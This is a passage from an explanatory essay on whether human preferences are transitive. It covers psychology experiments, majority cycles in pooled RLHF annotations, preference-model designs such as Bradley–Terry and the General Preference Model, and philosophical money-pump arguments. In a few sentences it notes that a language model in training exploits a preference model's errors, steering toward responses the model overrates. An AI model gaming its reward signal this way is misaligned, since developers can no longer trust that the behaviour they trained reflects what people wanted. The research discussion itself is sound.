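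He estimated that 51% of participants had this cyclic preference for the set above, 34% and 38% for two other sets, and 18% on average across all 11. The 51% is uncertain because his model, which assumes stable preferences, fitted that set badly. Nobody chose in the reverse cycle in the first round, but 18 people did in the second. The 26 people who repeated their cycle are stronger evidence of a cyclic preference, since a transitive person would have to make the same error twice.

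### How many people have cyclic preferences

*Risky decision making* lists three replications of Tversky's experiment that did not reproduce his pattern. They include *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) and the new experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues.

Bayesian analyses have been less favourable to transitivity than significance tests. A significance test may fail to reject transitivity because there are too few data. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predicted the data, so it can support either. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, found strong evidence against a mixture of rankings for three of Tversky's eight participants. One of them, the first participant, had passed the triangle test with a p-value of 0.34. Ranyard and colleagues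 calculated that this person's choices were ten times as probable under a model with no transitivity requirement as under a mixture of rankings.

Ranyard and colleagues combined Tversky's experiment with four others that used similar gambles, for a total of 116 people. They report strong evidence against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter of these people. The share among people in general is probably lower, because two of the five experiments selected participants for their cyclic choices. All five also used gambles designed to produce cycles.

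Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to help judge whether intransitive choices are errors. People tend to choose slowly and make more errors when they are nearly indifferent. If cycles were mostly errors, they should usually contain at least one slow choice. In two existing datasets, participants' majority choices violated transitivity in 21% and 15% of the possible cycles. Every choice was fast in 54% of these violations in the first dataset and in 90% in the second.

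Their full test counts a preference for A over B as real only if, within every time limit, the person chose A at least as often as B. One participant chose the first option over the second 65% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the third over the first 60% of the time, and all three preferences passed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no transitive preferences could explain such a case, whatever the noise. But this conclusion holds only if stronger preferences produce faster choices. If the academic with three rankings always decided equally fast, the test would wrongly count her cycle as real.

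Moral choices have looked more consistent. In a recent experiment, Michel Regenwetter and others asked people to compare violations of seven moral principles. Most people ranked violations of physical care as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Wasson and colleagues, who based their test of language models on this experiment, report that transitivity held under suitable models of variation. However, they also cite the experiment as an example of research that combines answers across items or conditions, and such averaging made several language models look transitive when their separate sets of choices were not.

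### Budgets and independence

Few people's budget choices pass exact tests of rationality. In the portfolio experiment from David Ahn and others (2014), which Aguiar and Kashaev used, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. GARP is a strict standard over 50 choices because a single careless one can create a violation.

People scored lower than GPT-3.5 did with its original wording, but they didn't necessarily choose worse, since even dividing every budget equally earns a perfect score. Repeated choices between gambles sometimes make it possible to tell slips from changes in taste, but that isn't possible here because each person faced a given budget only once.

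Violations of independence are common and mostly run in one direction. In a 1979 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people the version of Allais's gambles with a certain prize of 2,400. In the first choice, 82% took the certain prize. In the second, 83% took the larger prize, and 61% did both. The prizes were hypothetical, so the results may not apply to choices with real money. Random errors alone would not explain such a lopsided pattern if people were equally likely to err in either direction.

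### Whether people correct themselves

If people want to change their choices after learning that they violate an axiom, the violation was a mistake by their own standards. Tversky interviewed his participants afterwards and found that they did not know they had violated transitivity. Some of those who had compared college applicants firmly denied it and asked to see the records. After seeing the cycle, one of them said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the threshold rule, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose.

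The student accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it, so showing someone a cycle does not settle which of the two they should give up. In the gambles experiment, another participant described using the threshold rule. When asked whether it might produce cycles, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people revise choices that violate an axiom. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had people choose between Allais's gambles, read arguments for and against independence, and choose again. Most of those who had violated independence kept their choices. In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which axioms, including transitivity and independence, they wanted their choices to follow, then pointed out where their choices conflicted with those axioms. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms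 and revised their choices to agree with them.

This difference may have arisen because Slovic and Tversky's participants also read an argument for violating the axiom. People can easily endorse a general rule before they see what it requires, and those who are told about a conflict may feel that the experimenter expects a change. People who keep their choices, though, may not have understood the argument against those choices. Revisions are the best evidence that some violations are mistakes, but whether people revise their choices depends on what the experimenter explains.

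Having people rank their options may not be enough to remove cycles from their choices. Between the two rounds of choices in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, participants ranked the three gambles in each set, which forced them to state a transitive order. In the set with the most cycles, 59 people chose in a cycle before ranking and 57 afterwards. Nobody had told them that their choices were inconsistent, so the experiment did not test whether people revise cyclic choices once they know about them.

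### From gambles to written answers

Instructions to labellers can produce the same kind of cycle as Tversky's gambles. Suppose a guideline tells labellers to prefer the more accurate answer, or the clearer one if accuracy is about equal. Three answers score 3, 4 and 5 for accuracy and 3, 2 and 1 for clarity, and a one-point difference in accuracy counts as about equal. A labeller who follows the guideline will prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A consistency check would flag an error in these labels even though the labeller made none.

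We cannot estimate from these experiments how often people choose intransitively. Tversky's gambles always traded a bigger prize against a better chance of winning, at intervals he chose to encourage cycles. But one written answer is often better than another in every important respect, with no trade-off. When there is a trade-off, a reader has to estimate accuracy and clarity from the text, and may focus on different qualities in different pairs.

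Psychologists' methods for separating cyclic preferences from noise are also hard to apply to long answers. People can compare the same two gambles 20 times without remembering each choice, but they are likely to remember an essay. Preference data for reward models rarely contain repeated comparisons from which to estimate errors.

Choices between gambles are a matter of taste, so a cycle does not show that any particular choice was wrong. A task with a right answer can separate taste from bias. In *Sources of imprecision*, Mezzadri and Woodford studied attribute-by-attribute comparison by asking people which of two number sequences had the larger sum. A similar experiment with written answers could use factual questions and check whether labellers prefer a clear but wrong answer when they see it beside a correct one.

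How the answers are presented may also affect labellers' preferences. Tversky argued that voters are likely to form an overall impression of each candidate if the candidates speak in turn, and to compare them issue by issue if a debate covers one issue at a time. By the same reasoning, labellers who rate answers separately may weigh accuracy and clarity differently from labellers who compare answers side by side. Switching from comparisons to ratings would remove the cycles, but it might change which answer people prefer.

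## Cycles that come from pooling annotators

Preference datasets combine the choices of many labellers. Majority choices can form a cycle even when every labeller is consistent, as happens with three people whose rankings are rotations of one another. The labellers need not disagree about values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one labeller may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each can apply their own reading perfectly, so testing them individually would find no inconsistency, but their majority choices could still form a cycle.

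### How likely a majority cycle is

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. It assumes that there are at least three labellers, that each has a strict ranking of all n responses to a prompt, and that these rankings are independent random draws. If every ranking is equally likely, then

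P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of labellers.

With three labellers and three responses, the majorities form a cycle only if the labellers' rankings are the three rotations of one order, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. That happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance that at least one of these triples forms a cycle is about 44%. With 120 responses it is about 90%, and counting the overlapping triples would raise both figures.

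Uniform rankings describe real labellers poorly, because they make an excellent answer and a useless one equally popular. The paper therefore proves a similar bound for the Luce model, which gives each response a weight λ. A labeller picks a first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, and the constants in the bound now depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

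The second result is less damaging to reward models than it looks, because the cycles come from using too few labellers. In the Luce model, a labeller ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the reward. Unless some weights are equal, the population as a whole has no cycle and a scalar reward describes it perfectly. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a panel of three labellers produces a majority cycle 1.1% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost never does. In the theorem, the panel size stays fixed while the number of responses grows within the same range of weights, so more and more responses are nearly tied and a small panel orders them erratically. More labellers would fix this, whereas a model that can represent cycles would only learn the panel's noise.

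Adding labellers usually makes cycles less likely, but not when every ranking is equally common in the population, because there is then no majority preference. In that case, the chance of a cycle among three responses rises from 5.6% with three labellers to 8.8% with a very large number.

### What annotation data show

The theorem's authors ran simulations but did not test annotation data. A better guide is SUSHI, a dataset in which 5,000 people in Japan each ranked ten kinds of sushi. Since everyone gave a complete ranking, no individual could be cyclic, and any cycle would have to come from pooling. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, checked all the triples of sushi in two groups:

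| Group | Transitive triples | Strongly transitive triples |
|---|---|---|
| 249 women aged 30–49 from two regions | 100% | 69.2% |
| All 5,000 people | 100% | 76.7% |

The smaller group was chosen to limit disagreement between people, so its lack of cycles would mean little alone, but the full dataset had no cycles either. Ten kinds of sushi form 120 triples, and about ten of these would be cyclic if people ranked the sushi uniformly at random, so real tastes are evidently far from uniform. But about a quarter of the triples in the full dataset failed strong transitivity, so a single score for each kind of sushi, as in the Bradley–Terry model, does not fit the preference percentages exactly.

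Chen, Feng and Yu wanted to know this because they use transitivity to pay labellers for honest answers when nobody can check them. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B. The scheme picks a third item, C, and looks up how one colleague compared C with B and how another compared C with A. The labeller gains 2 points if C falls between A and B, loses 2 if the three answers form a cycle, and otherwise gets nothing. In the group of 249, 76% of people earned a positive average payment with honest answers, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. Like other consistency checks, the scheme can't detect when all labellers reverse their answers, and they would earn just as much. It also assumes that labellers have similar tastes, so someone with unusual but sincere preferences could lose money by being honest.

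The sushi results may not carry over to language-model responses, and there is much less evidence about how people judge those. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates for their large set of human preferences, but the rates are for language-model judges, not the people who labelled it. The closest figure comes from the human comparisons of summaries that Liu, Guo and colleagues repaired, in which 98.4% of sets of five had no cycle. This figure may overstate how consistent the labellers were. Adding the comparisons that a ranking implied doubled the size of the data, so many pairs had no label, and a missing comparison cannot complete a cycle.

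Most preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so no cycle can appear in them. The lack of reported cycles in such data is therefore not evidence that people's pooled preferences are transitive.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

If pooled data mix real disagreement with careless or arbitrary answers, a developer might want to remove the least consistent people first. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much difference this would make using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts.

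Some of the inconsistency the researchers found is hard to defend. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same plan. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

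Their filter used a different measure, which involves neither cycles nor repeated questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and theme, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance in random groups of the same person's ratings

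A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. They compared the votes when raters were drawn from the whole group with the votes when they were drawn from only the more consistent half. According to the paper, removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority vote on 18.6% of prompts.

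The 18.6% figure may be too high. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of raters votes, and 11 when only the less consistent half does. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% matches the sum of the two counts. Filtering out inconsistent raters would flip only the 17, or about 11%.

It is also unclear whether the filter removes errors or opinions. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, so it does not average out as random noise would. But a theme can contain both mild and dangerous requests. Someone who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95 will look inconsistent, while someone who rates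 both at 95 will look reliable. Filtering would then favour strict raters over discerning ones. Asking the same people the same questions again would better distinguish error from opinion. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Models that keep cycles

Some developers prefer to represent cycles in pooled preferences rather than remove them. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model π to do as well as possible against its most effective rival π′:

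max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a labeller prefers a response from π to one from π′. In a cycle, every response is beaten by another, so the best strategy is to vary the responses. Suppose labellers choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. The best strategy is then to produce A and B one time in six each, and C two times in three. C gets the largest share because A beats B by a wide margin, and C beats A. Against this mixture, every response wins exactly half the time.

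The method does not always preserve variety. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* proves that, when no pair is tied, the solution is a single response if and only if that response beats every other one. In one example, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The trained model would always produce the fourth, although almost half of the labellers prefer each alternative to it. The paper also proves that such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result relies on the same assumption of random rankings as the result on cycles. Neither result accounts for the penalty that developers apply in practice when a model strays from a reference model. That penalty itself preserves some variety.

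Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. An ordinary pairwise model can, but it must run once for every pair, or 4,950 times for 100 responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed the General Preference Model to avoid this cost. This is the design, described earlier, that represents each response as a list of numbers, so it reads each response only once. In the smallest version, response i becomes the pair (a_i, b_i), and

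log-odds of i over j = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

If every b equals 1, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Longer lists sum several such terms and can represent any pattern of preferences.

To test the design, Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles from the ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. The General Preference Model learned these cycles almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The test did not measure how often people's preferences contain cycles.

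*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* identifies a weakness in this design. Suppose one excellent response beats three others that form a cycle. With two numbers per response, the model cannot represent this. Every response that the excellent one beats must lie less than half a turn from it in the same direction, and responses confined to half a circle have a clear order. Longer lists help, but the paper proves that for any fixed length there is some cyclic pattern that leaves no room for a response that beats everything in it. Its hybrid model adds a separate reward:

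log-odds of i over j = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic term

The cyclic term has the same form as the General Preference Model, but its size is limited, so a response with a high enough reward is always preferred. The hybrid is mathematically a General Preference Model that uses a longer list of numbers and reserves some of them for the reward. A larger General Preference Model could represent the same patterns, but the hybrid has the advantage of a built-in ranking.

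In a test with one dominant response and three others in an artificial cycle, models first reached about 75% accuracy, the score expected from learning the three easy pairs and guessing the other three. They then learned the cycle. The hybrid passed the first stage faster than the General Preference Model and finished with higher accuracy.

The results on RewardBench 2 are less clear:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid |
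|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains are about as large as the effect of minor design choices. Removing a constraint on one version of the Llama hybrid, for example, raised its score from 70.7% to 71.3%. The benchmark also tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so a better score does not show that the hybrid has captured real cycles.

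The hybrid also does not cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic part. The theory requires the lists in the cyclic part to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about 0.13 and −0.51, and the paper acknowledges that the cyclic part may have captured some of the ranking. Even a genuine cyclic part would not prove that majority preferences form a cycle, since Singh and Davidov show that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive.

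The hybrid's best results in training a language model came from a schedule that gives the cyclic part less weight at first. In round t, the ranking part is multiplied by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. Over three rounds, the cyclic part's weight rises from 0 to 0.29 to 0.42, while the ranking part's weight falls from 2 to 1.58. After the third round, the Gemma version won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for training with a Bradley–Terry model. Since the schedule relies mostly on the ranking, this is weak evidence that the cycles helped.

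### What a scalar model gains by pooling

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that an unrestricted preference model, which can represent cycles, may make larger errors than a scalar model trained on the same number of labels. The scalar model learns about A and B from their direct comparison and from how each did against every other response, while the unrestricted model has only the direct comparison. A language model in training will learn to exploit any such errors.

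They illustrate this with K responses and n labels for every pair. The true preferences come from rewards that add up to zero and lie between −1/4 and 1/4:

P(i over j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j

This is a simpler, linear formula related to Bradley–Terry. Y_ij is the share of labellers who chose i over j. The derivation compares two ways to estimate the preferences.

1. The unrestricted estimate of P(i over j) is just Y_ij, which uses n labels. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent labels is likely to stray from its true value. Applying it to all M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs at once shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate is off by more than √(log(2M/δ) / 2n).
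2. The scalar estimate of r_i adds up Y_ij − 1/2 over all the other responses and divides by K. This is right on average, because the sum of r_i − r_j over all j is K·r_i when the rewards add up to zero. It draws on (K − 1)n labels. The estimated preference is 1/2 plus the difference between two estimated rewards, cut off at 0 and 1. With the same probability, no estimate is off by more than √(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK²).

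The first limit is larger than the second by a factor that grows like √K. Formenti and colleagues look at the largest error because training steers towards responses that the preference model overrates, rather than sampling pairs at random.

Comparing two upper limits does not prove that the actual errors differ, and the paper calls the argument heuristic. In this example, though, the typical errors can be calculated directly. When preferences are close to even, the standard error of the unrestricted estimate is 1/(2√n), and that of the scalar estimate is √(2/K) times as large. The table gives the upper limits and standard errors in percentage points, for 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05.

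| Responses | Limit, unrestricted | Limit, scalar | Typical error, unrestricted | Typical error, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 10.4 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 24.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

The scalar model does better here partly because the example assumes that it is correct. If the true preferences were a cycle of two-thirds majorities, the scalar estimates would approach 50% for every pair, and collecting more labels would not remove the resulting error of 16.7 percentage points. The unrestricted estimates would keep improving with more labels. The unrestricted model is therefore safer only if the cycles in the population are larger than the sampling error, and the sushi data suggest that they often are not.

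The example also exaggerates the drawback for models that developers use. The General Preference Model computes one list of numbers per response and uses it in every comparison, so it does not learn each pair separately. On RewardBench 2, it was about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. This is somewhat reassuring about its average error, but not about the rare large errors that training would exploit.

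Formenti and colleagues propose looking for those errors by training several preference models on different prompts and measuring how much they disagree. Like a consistency check, this needs no labels. They trained five General Preference models and compared the average prediction with the verdicts of a language-model judge standing in for people. The two matched on 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth where the models disagreed least and on 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. A developer can therefore use disagreement to choose which comparisons to send to human labellers first, but this method misses any error that all five models share.

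## Whether coherence should be imposed on human preferences

Developers who delete cycles from preference data assume that cyclic preferences are mistakes, while those who train models that can represent cycles allow that some may be worth keeping. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such preferences are mistakes, often by asking what would happen to a person who acted on them.

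### The money pump

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a hypothetical Mr. S. who can choose among three university jobs: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because $1,000 matters more to him than the higher rank.

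Whichever job Mr. S. takes, he would rather have another, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that he cannot choose rationally among the three. He is also easy to exploit. In the version that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells, the professor starts with the top job and a dean charges $20 for each swap:

| Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Full professor | Assistant professor | $20 |
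| Assistant professor | Associate professor | $40 |
| Associate professor | Full professor | $60 |

The professor wanted every swap, but he ends up back in his original job and $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same swaps again. The argument requires only that someone who prefers one thing to another would pay some small amount, not necessarily $20, to get it.

### An agent who looks ahead

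A professor who knows the dean's plan can work backwards from the last offer. If he reached it, he would accept and end up a full professor who had paid $60. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to that outcome, while refusing it leaves him an assistant professor who has paid $20, which he prefers. So he will accept the first offer and refuse the second. He has not been exploited, because he has paid $20 for a job he likes better.

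Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a way round this defence. The dean makes three offers in all, but repeats any offer that the professor refuses. If the professor refuses once, the trading continues, and he makes two swaps instead of three and finishes as an associate professor who has paid $40. He would rather be a full professor who has paid $60, so he accepts every offer even though he can see where they lead.

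This reasoning has a weak point, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out to avoid. The professor must expect to act rationally later even if he has just done something irrational. Gustafsson's book describes a scheme without this problem, in which the dean asks for money only at the start:

1. The professor can pay $20 to keep his full professorship and hear no more offers.
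2. If he refuses, the dean offers a free swap to associate professor.
3. If he refuses that too, the dean offers a free swap to assistant professor.

At step 3 he would accept the offer. At step 2 he is therefore choosing between associate and assistant professor, and would take associate. At step 1 he is choosing between a full professorship that costs $20 and an associate professorship, so he pays. He could have kept his job without paying by refusing all three offers. Each choice that his preferences recommend ends the negotiation, so the argument makes no assumption about what he would do after a mistake. Gustafsson calculates that with enough rounds, the dean could collect over $1,000,000.

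The professor might instead resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and keep to that plan. Gustafsson objects that at step 3 the professor would have to turn down a job he prefers, even though the dean could no longer take any money from him. If the professor changes his preferences to make the plan easier to follow, he gives up his cyclic preferences, which is the conclusion the argument is meant to support.

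### Whether exploitation proves a mistake

Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but denies that this alone makes them irrational, because a well-grounded attitude can still have bad consequences. Suppose someone has reason to expect that they will be brainwashed into being too sceptical of some claim. They are right not to trust their future opinion, yet a bookmaker can offer them bets, some now and some later, that together guarantee a loss. Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the professor does not expect his judgment to get worse.

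In his other example, a wife prefers y to x and x to z, and her husband prefers z to y. They own things jointly but trade separately. A dealer can sell the wife y for x, the husband z for y, and the wife x for z, charging a fee each time. The couple has lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences. A majority cycle in pooled data may make a group of labellers exploitable in the same way.

Gustafsson replies that, for a single person, it makes no difference how rarely deans behave like this, because whether someone is rational should not depend on luck. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that money pumps are far-fetched. But even if the argument succeeds, it does not show which of his three preferences the professor should give up.

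### Incomparable options

A labeller who must pick one of two answers may have no real preference between them, unlike the professor, who pays to satisfy his preferences. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options. He doubted the completeness axiom more than the others, even as an ideal.

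The main argument that some options are incomparable is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with higher pay, is better than the original one.
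3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. The original careers are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other.

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. One of her examples is the relative creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that runs from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the worst sculptor, and one small step up the series could hardly make two artists incomparable, so she concludes that he is comparable to Michelangelo too. John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there may be no fact about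 which standard relation holds. Others think that one career is better and we do not know which. A better-informed labeller would be sure to help only if this last view is right.

Forced choices between incomparable answers can produce cycles. Suppose a labeller cannot compare A and B, and A+ is A with a spelling mistake corrected. The labeller always prefers A+ to A, but picks at random when comparing B with either of them. A quarter of the time, the labeller will choose A over B and B over A+, which forms a cycle with the choice of A+ over A. Only the choice of A+ over A reflects a real preference, and a developer who breaks the cycle by dropping a choice at random has a one-in-three chance of dropping that one.

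Such a labeller could also fail the value-ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues, which requires that a better version of an option never win less often than a worse one. A person who is torn at every step should pass, because the option's win rate would stay flat at 50%. But if each of the 20 trials per step were a coin flip, the observed rate would almost always drop somewhere among the seven versions by chance.

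Treating options as incomparable may also leave people worse off. Someone could leave law for music, and later leave music for a slightly worse legal career, without either move being a mistake by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome finds nothing irrational in this if the person has disowned the earlier choice. The puzzling case is someone who stands by both choices. Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational too, but this argument needs more assumptions than his argument against cyclic preferences. One is that people should avoid any choice that might leave them worse off and cannot leave them better off.

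### Different values and unknown odds

Some cycles come from clear preferences. Rabinowicz describes three boxes of Christmas-tree ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball in slightly different shades. A buyer comparing the first and second boxes can see a difference only in the blue balls, and prefers the second box's. Only the green balls look different between the second and third boxes, and the buyer prefers the third's. Only the red balls look different between the third and first boxes, and the buyer prefers the first's. Each choice improves one colour without visibly worsening the others, yet the choices form a cycle. A colour meter would detect the differences the buyer missed, so poor information could still explain this cycle.

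The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have defended a more radical view, that different factors can properly matter in different comparisons. Most people would rather endure a severe pain than a slightly milder one that lasts far longer. A long enough series of such steps leads from the severe pain to a mild headache lasting an immense time, yet many people would choose that headache over the severe pain. They choose by duration when the pains are similar in intensity, but by intensity when it differs greatly. Critics usually reply that nobody can imagine such durations well enough to trust these judgments. That reply has less force against everyday trade-offs, such as ignoring a small difference in accuracy between two answers but not a large one.

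Aversion to unknown odds conflicts with expected utility theory without creating a cycle. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than a third of the balls are black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than a third are black. They may prefer bets whose odds they know, which need not be a mistake.

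Gustafsson uses money pumps against both these preferences and Allais's. The simplest targets someone who prefers a certain $500,000 to a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000, but prefers Allais's gamble IV (a 10% chance of $2,500,000) to gamble III (an 11% chance of $500,000). This person holds gamble IV. If one of tickets 1–11 comes up, a dealer will offer a certain $500,000 in exchange for the remaining 10/11 chance. The person expects to accept, which would turn gamble IV into gamble III. To prevent the offer, they pay a fee in advance, though they could have refused the swap later for free. Whether the fee is foolish depends on whether people can count on themselves to refuse, which is also the dispute over the professor's resolution.

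### Which differences count

Davidson and colleagues considered an objection to transitivity: someone might prefer x to y and y to z today, and z to x tomorrow. They replied that if the person's values have changed, x today and x tomorrow are different alternatives, so there is no cycle. But the same reply can remove any cycle, which is a problem for testing transitivity.

Broome made this problem well known. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. They also prefer mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome is not cowardly, so we can treat it as a different option from staying at home instead of mountaineering, which removes the cycle. Someone must therefore decide which differences between options count before a consistency check can rule out any preferences.

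Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. Under this rule, people may care about being cowardly but not about the mere fact that another option was available. The rule keeps the axioms from becoming empty, but applying it requires a judgment that the axioms do not provide about what is reasonable to care about.

The same problem arises when a labeller compares one response with two different alternatives. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an opinion on their first poem. Response A is brief praise, B is the same praise with two trivial corrections, and C is a frank and useful critique. The labeller prefers A to B because the corrections seem petty, and B to C because the critique is harsh. But the labeller prefers C to A because the praise looks evasive next to the critique.

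If "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different options, the labeller has been consistent. Brief praise withholds nothing of value when the only alternative is two petty corrections. But the chatbot could have written any of the three responses, and the poet will see only one, so if the praise is evasive, it is evasive whichever alternative the labeller saw. When training a chatbot, this is a good reason to count A as one option and to suspect that the labeller overlooked something when comparing it with B.

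A model's design can settle the question before anyone discusses it. A scalar reward model has to treat A as the same option in both comparisons, while a pairwise preference model can treat it differently in each. Almost everyone agrees that A is the same answer whether it is shown first or second, so position bias counts as an error. The fixed roles in Andrews's proposed tests reflect a less obvious decision about what counts as the same option.

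### The case for imposing coherence

A chatbot has to send some answer even if people's preferences among the candidates form a cycle, but choosing one doesn't require a ranking. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the person can still make a sensible choice from the whole set, for example by regarding all the options as equally acceptable. But many training methods require more than a choice from one set. A scalar reward has to rank the answers or tie them, and a procedure that always replaced the current answer with one that beats it would go round the cycle forever.

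There is also no reason to preserve noise. A labeller who clicks the wrong button hasn't expressed a preference, so training a model to reproduce the mistake doesn't serve anyone's preferences. Some people correct their own inconsistent choices once they know about them.

Ajayi and colleagues give a different reason, which is that others cannot rely on an agent if its choice in one situation does not help predict its choice in the next, even if each choice is acceptable. This is a good argument for wanting a coherent chatbot, but not for believing that the people who trained it have coherent preferences. A developer could therefore treat the ranking as a decision about how the chatbot should behave, without claiming that it describes what people want. Coherence would still not make that decision a good one, since, as Andrews notes, it does not limit which goals a system pursues.

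### Three ways to handle a cycle

Suppose someone asks whether their savings will last through retirement, and they will not. Answer A bluntly gives the year in which the money will run out. Answer B is less exact but sympathetic and long. Answer C is two gentle, rather vague sentences. The scores run from 1 (worst) to 3 (best):

| Answer | Accuracy | Kindness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
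| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A labeller who prefers whichever answer is better on two of three qualities can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

**Delete the cycle.** The developer drops one of the three verdicts, and the other two give a ranking:

| Verdict dropped | Resulting ranking | Identical to ranking by |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Accuracy |
| A over B | B, C, A | Kindness |
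| B over C | C, A, B | Brevity |

The labeller gave the three qualities equal weight, but deleting any one verdict leaves a ranking by one quality alone. A developer who drops a verdict at random has therefore chosen at random which quality matters. Deliberately dropping the verdict that C is better than A may be sensible, because people planning their retirement need accurate figures. But that is a decision about values, and the developer should not describe it as correcting an error.

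The developer can model several orderings by keeping all three rankings, one for each quality. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, shows that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences in much this way, with one option counting as better only if every function in the set agrees. Here no pair of answers appears in the same order in all three rankings, so none of the three answers is better than another. All three rankings would still place a fourth answer below B if it were less accurate, less kind and longer.

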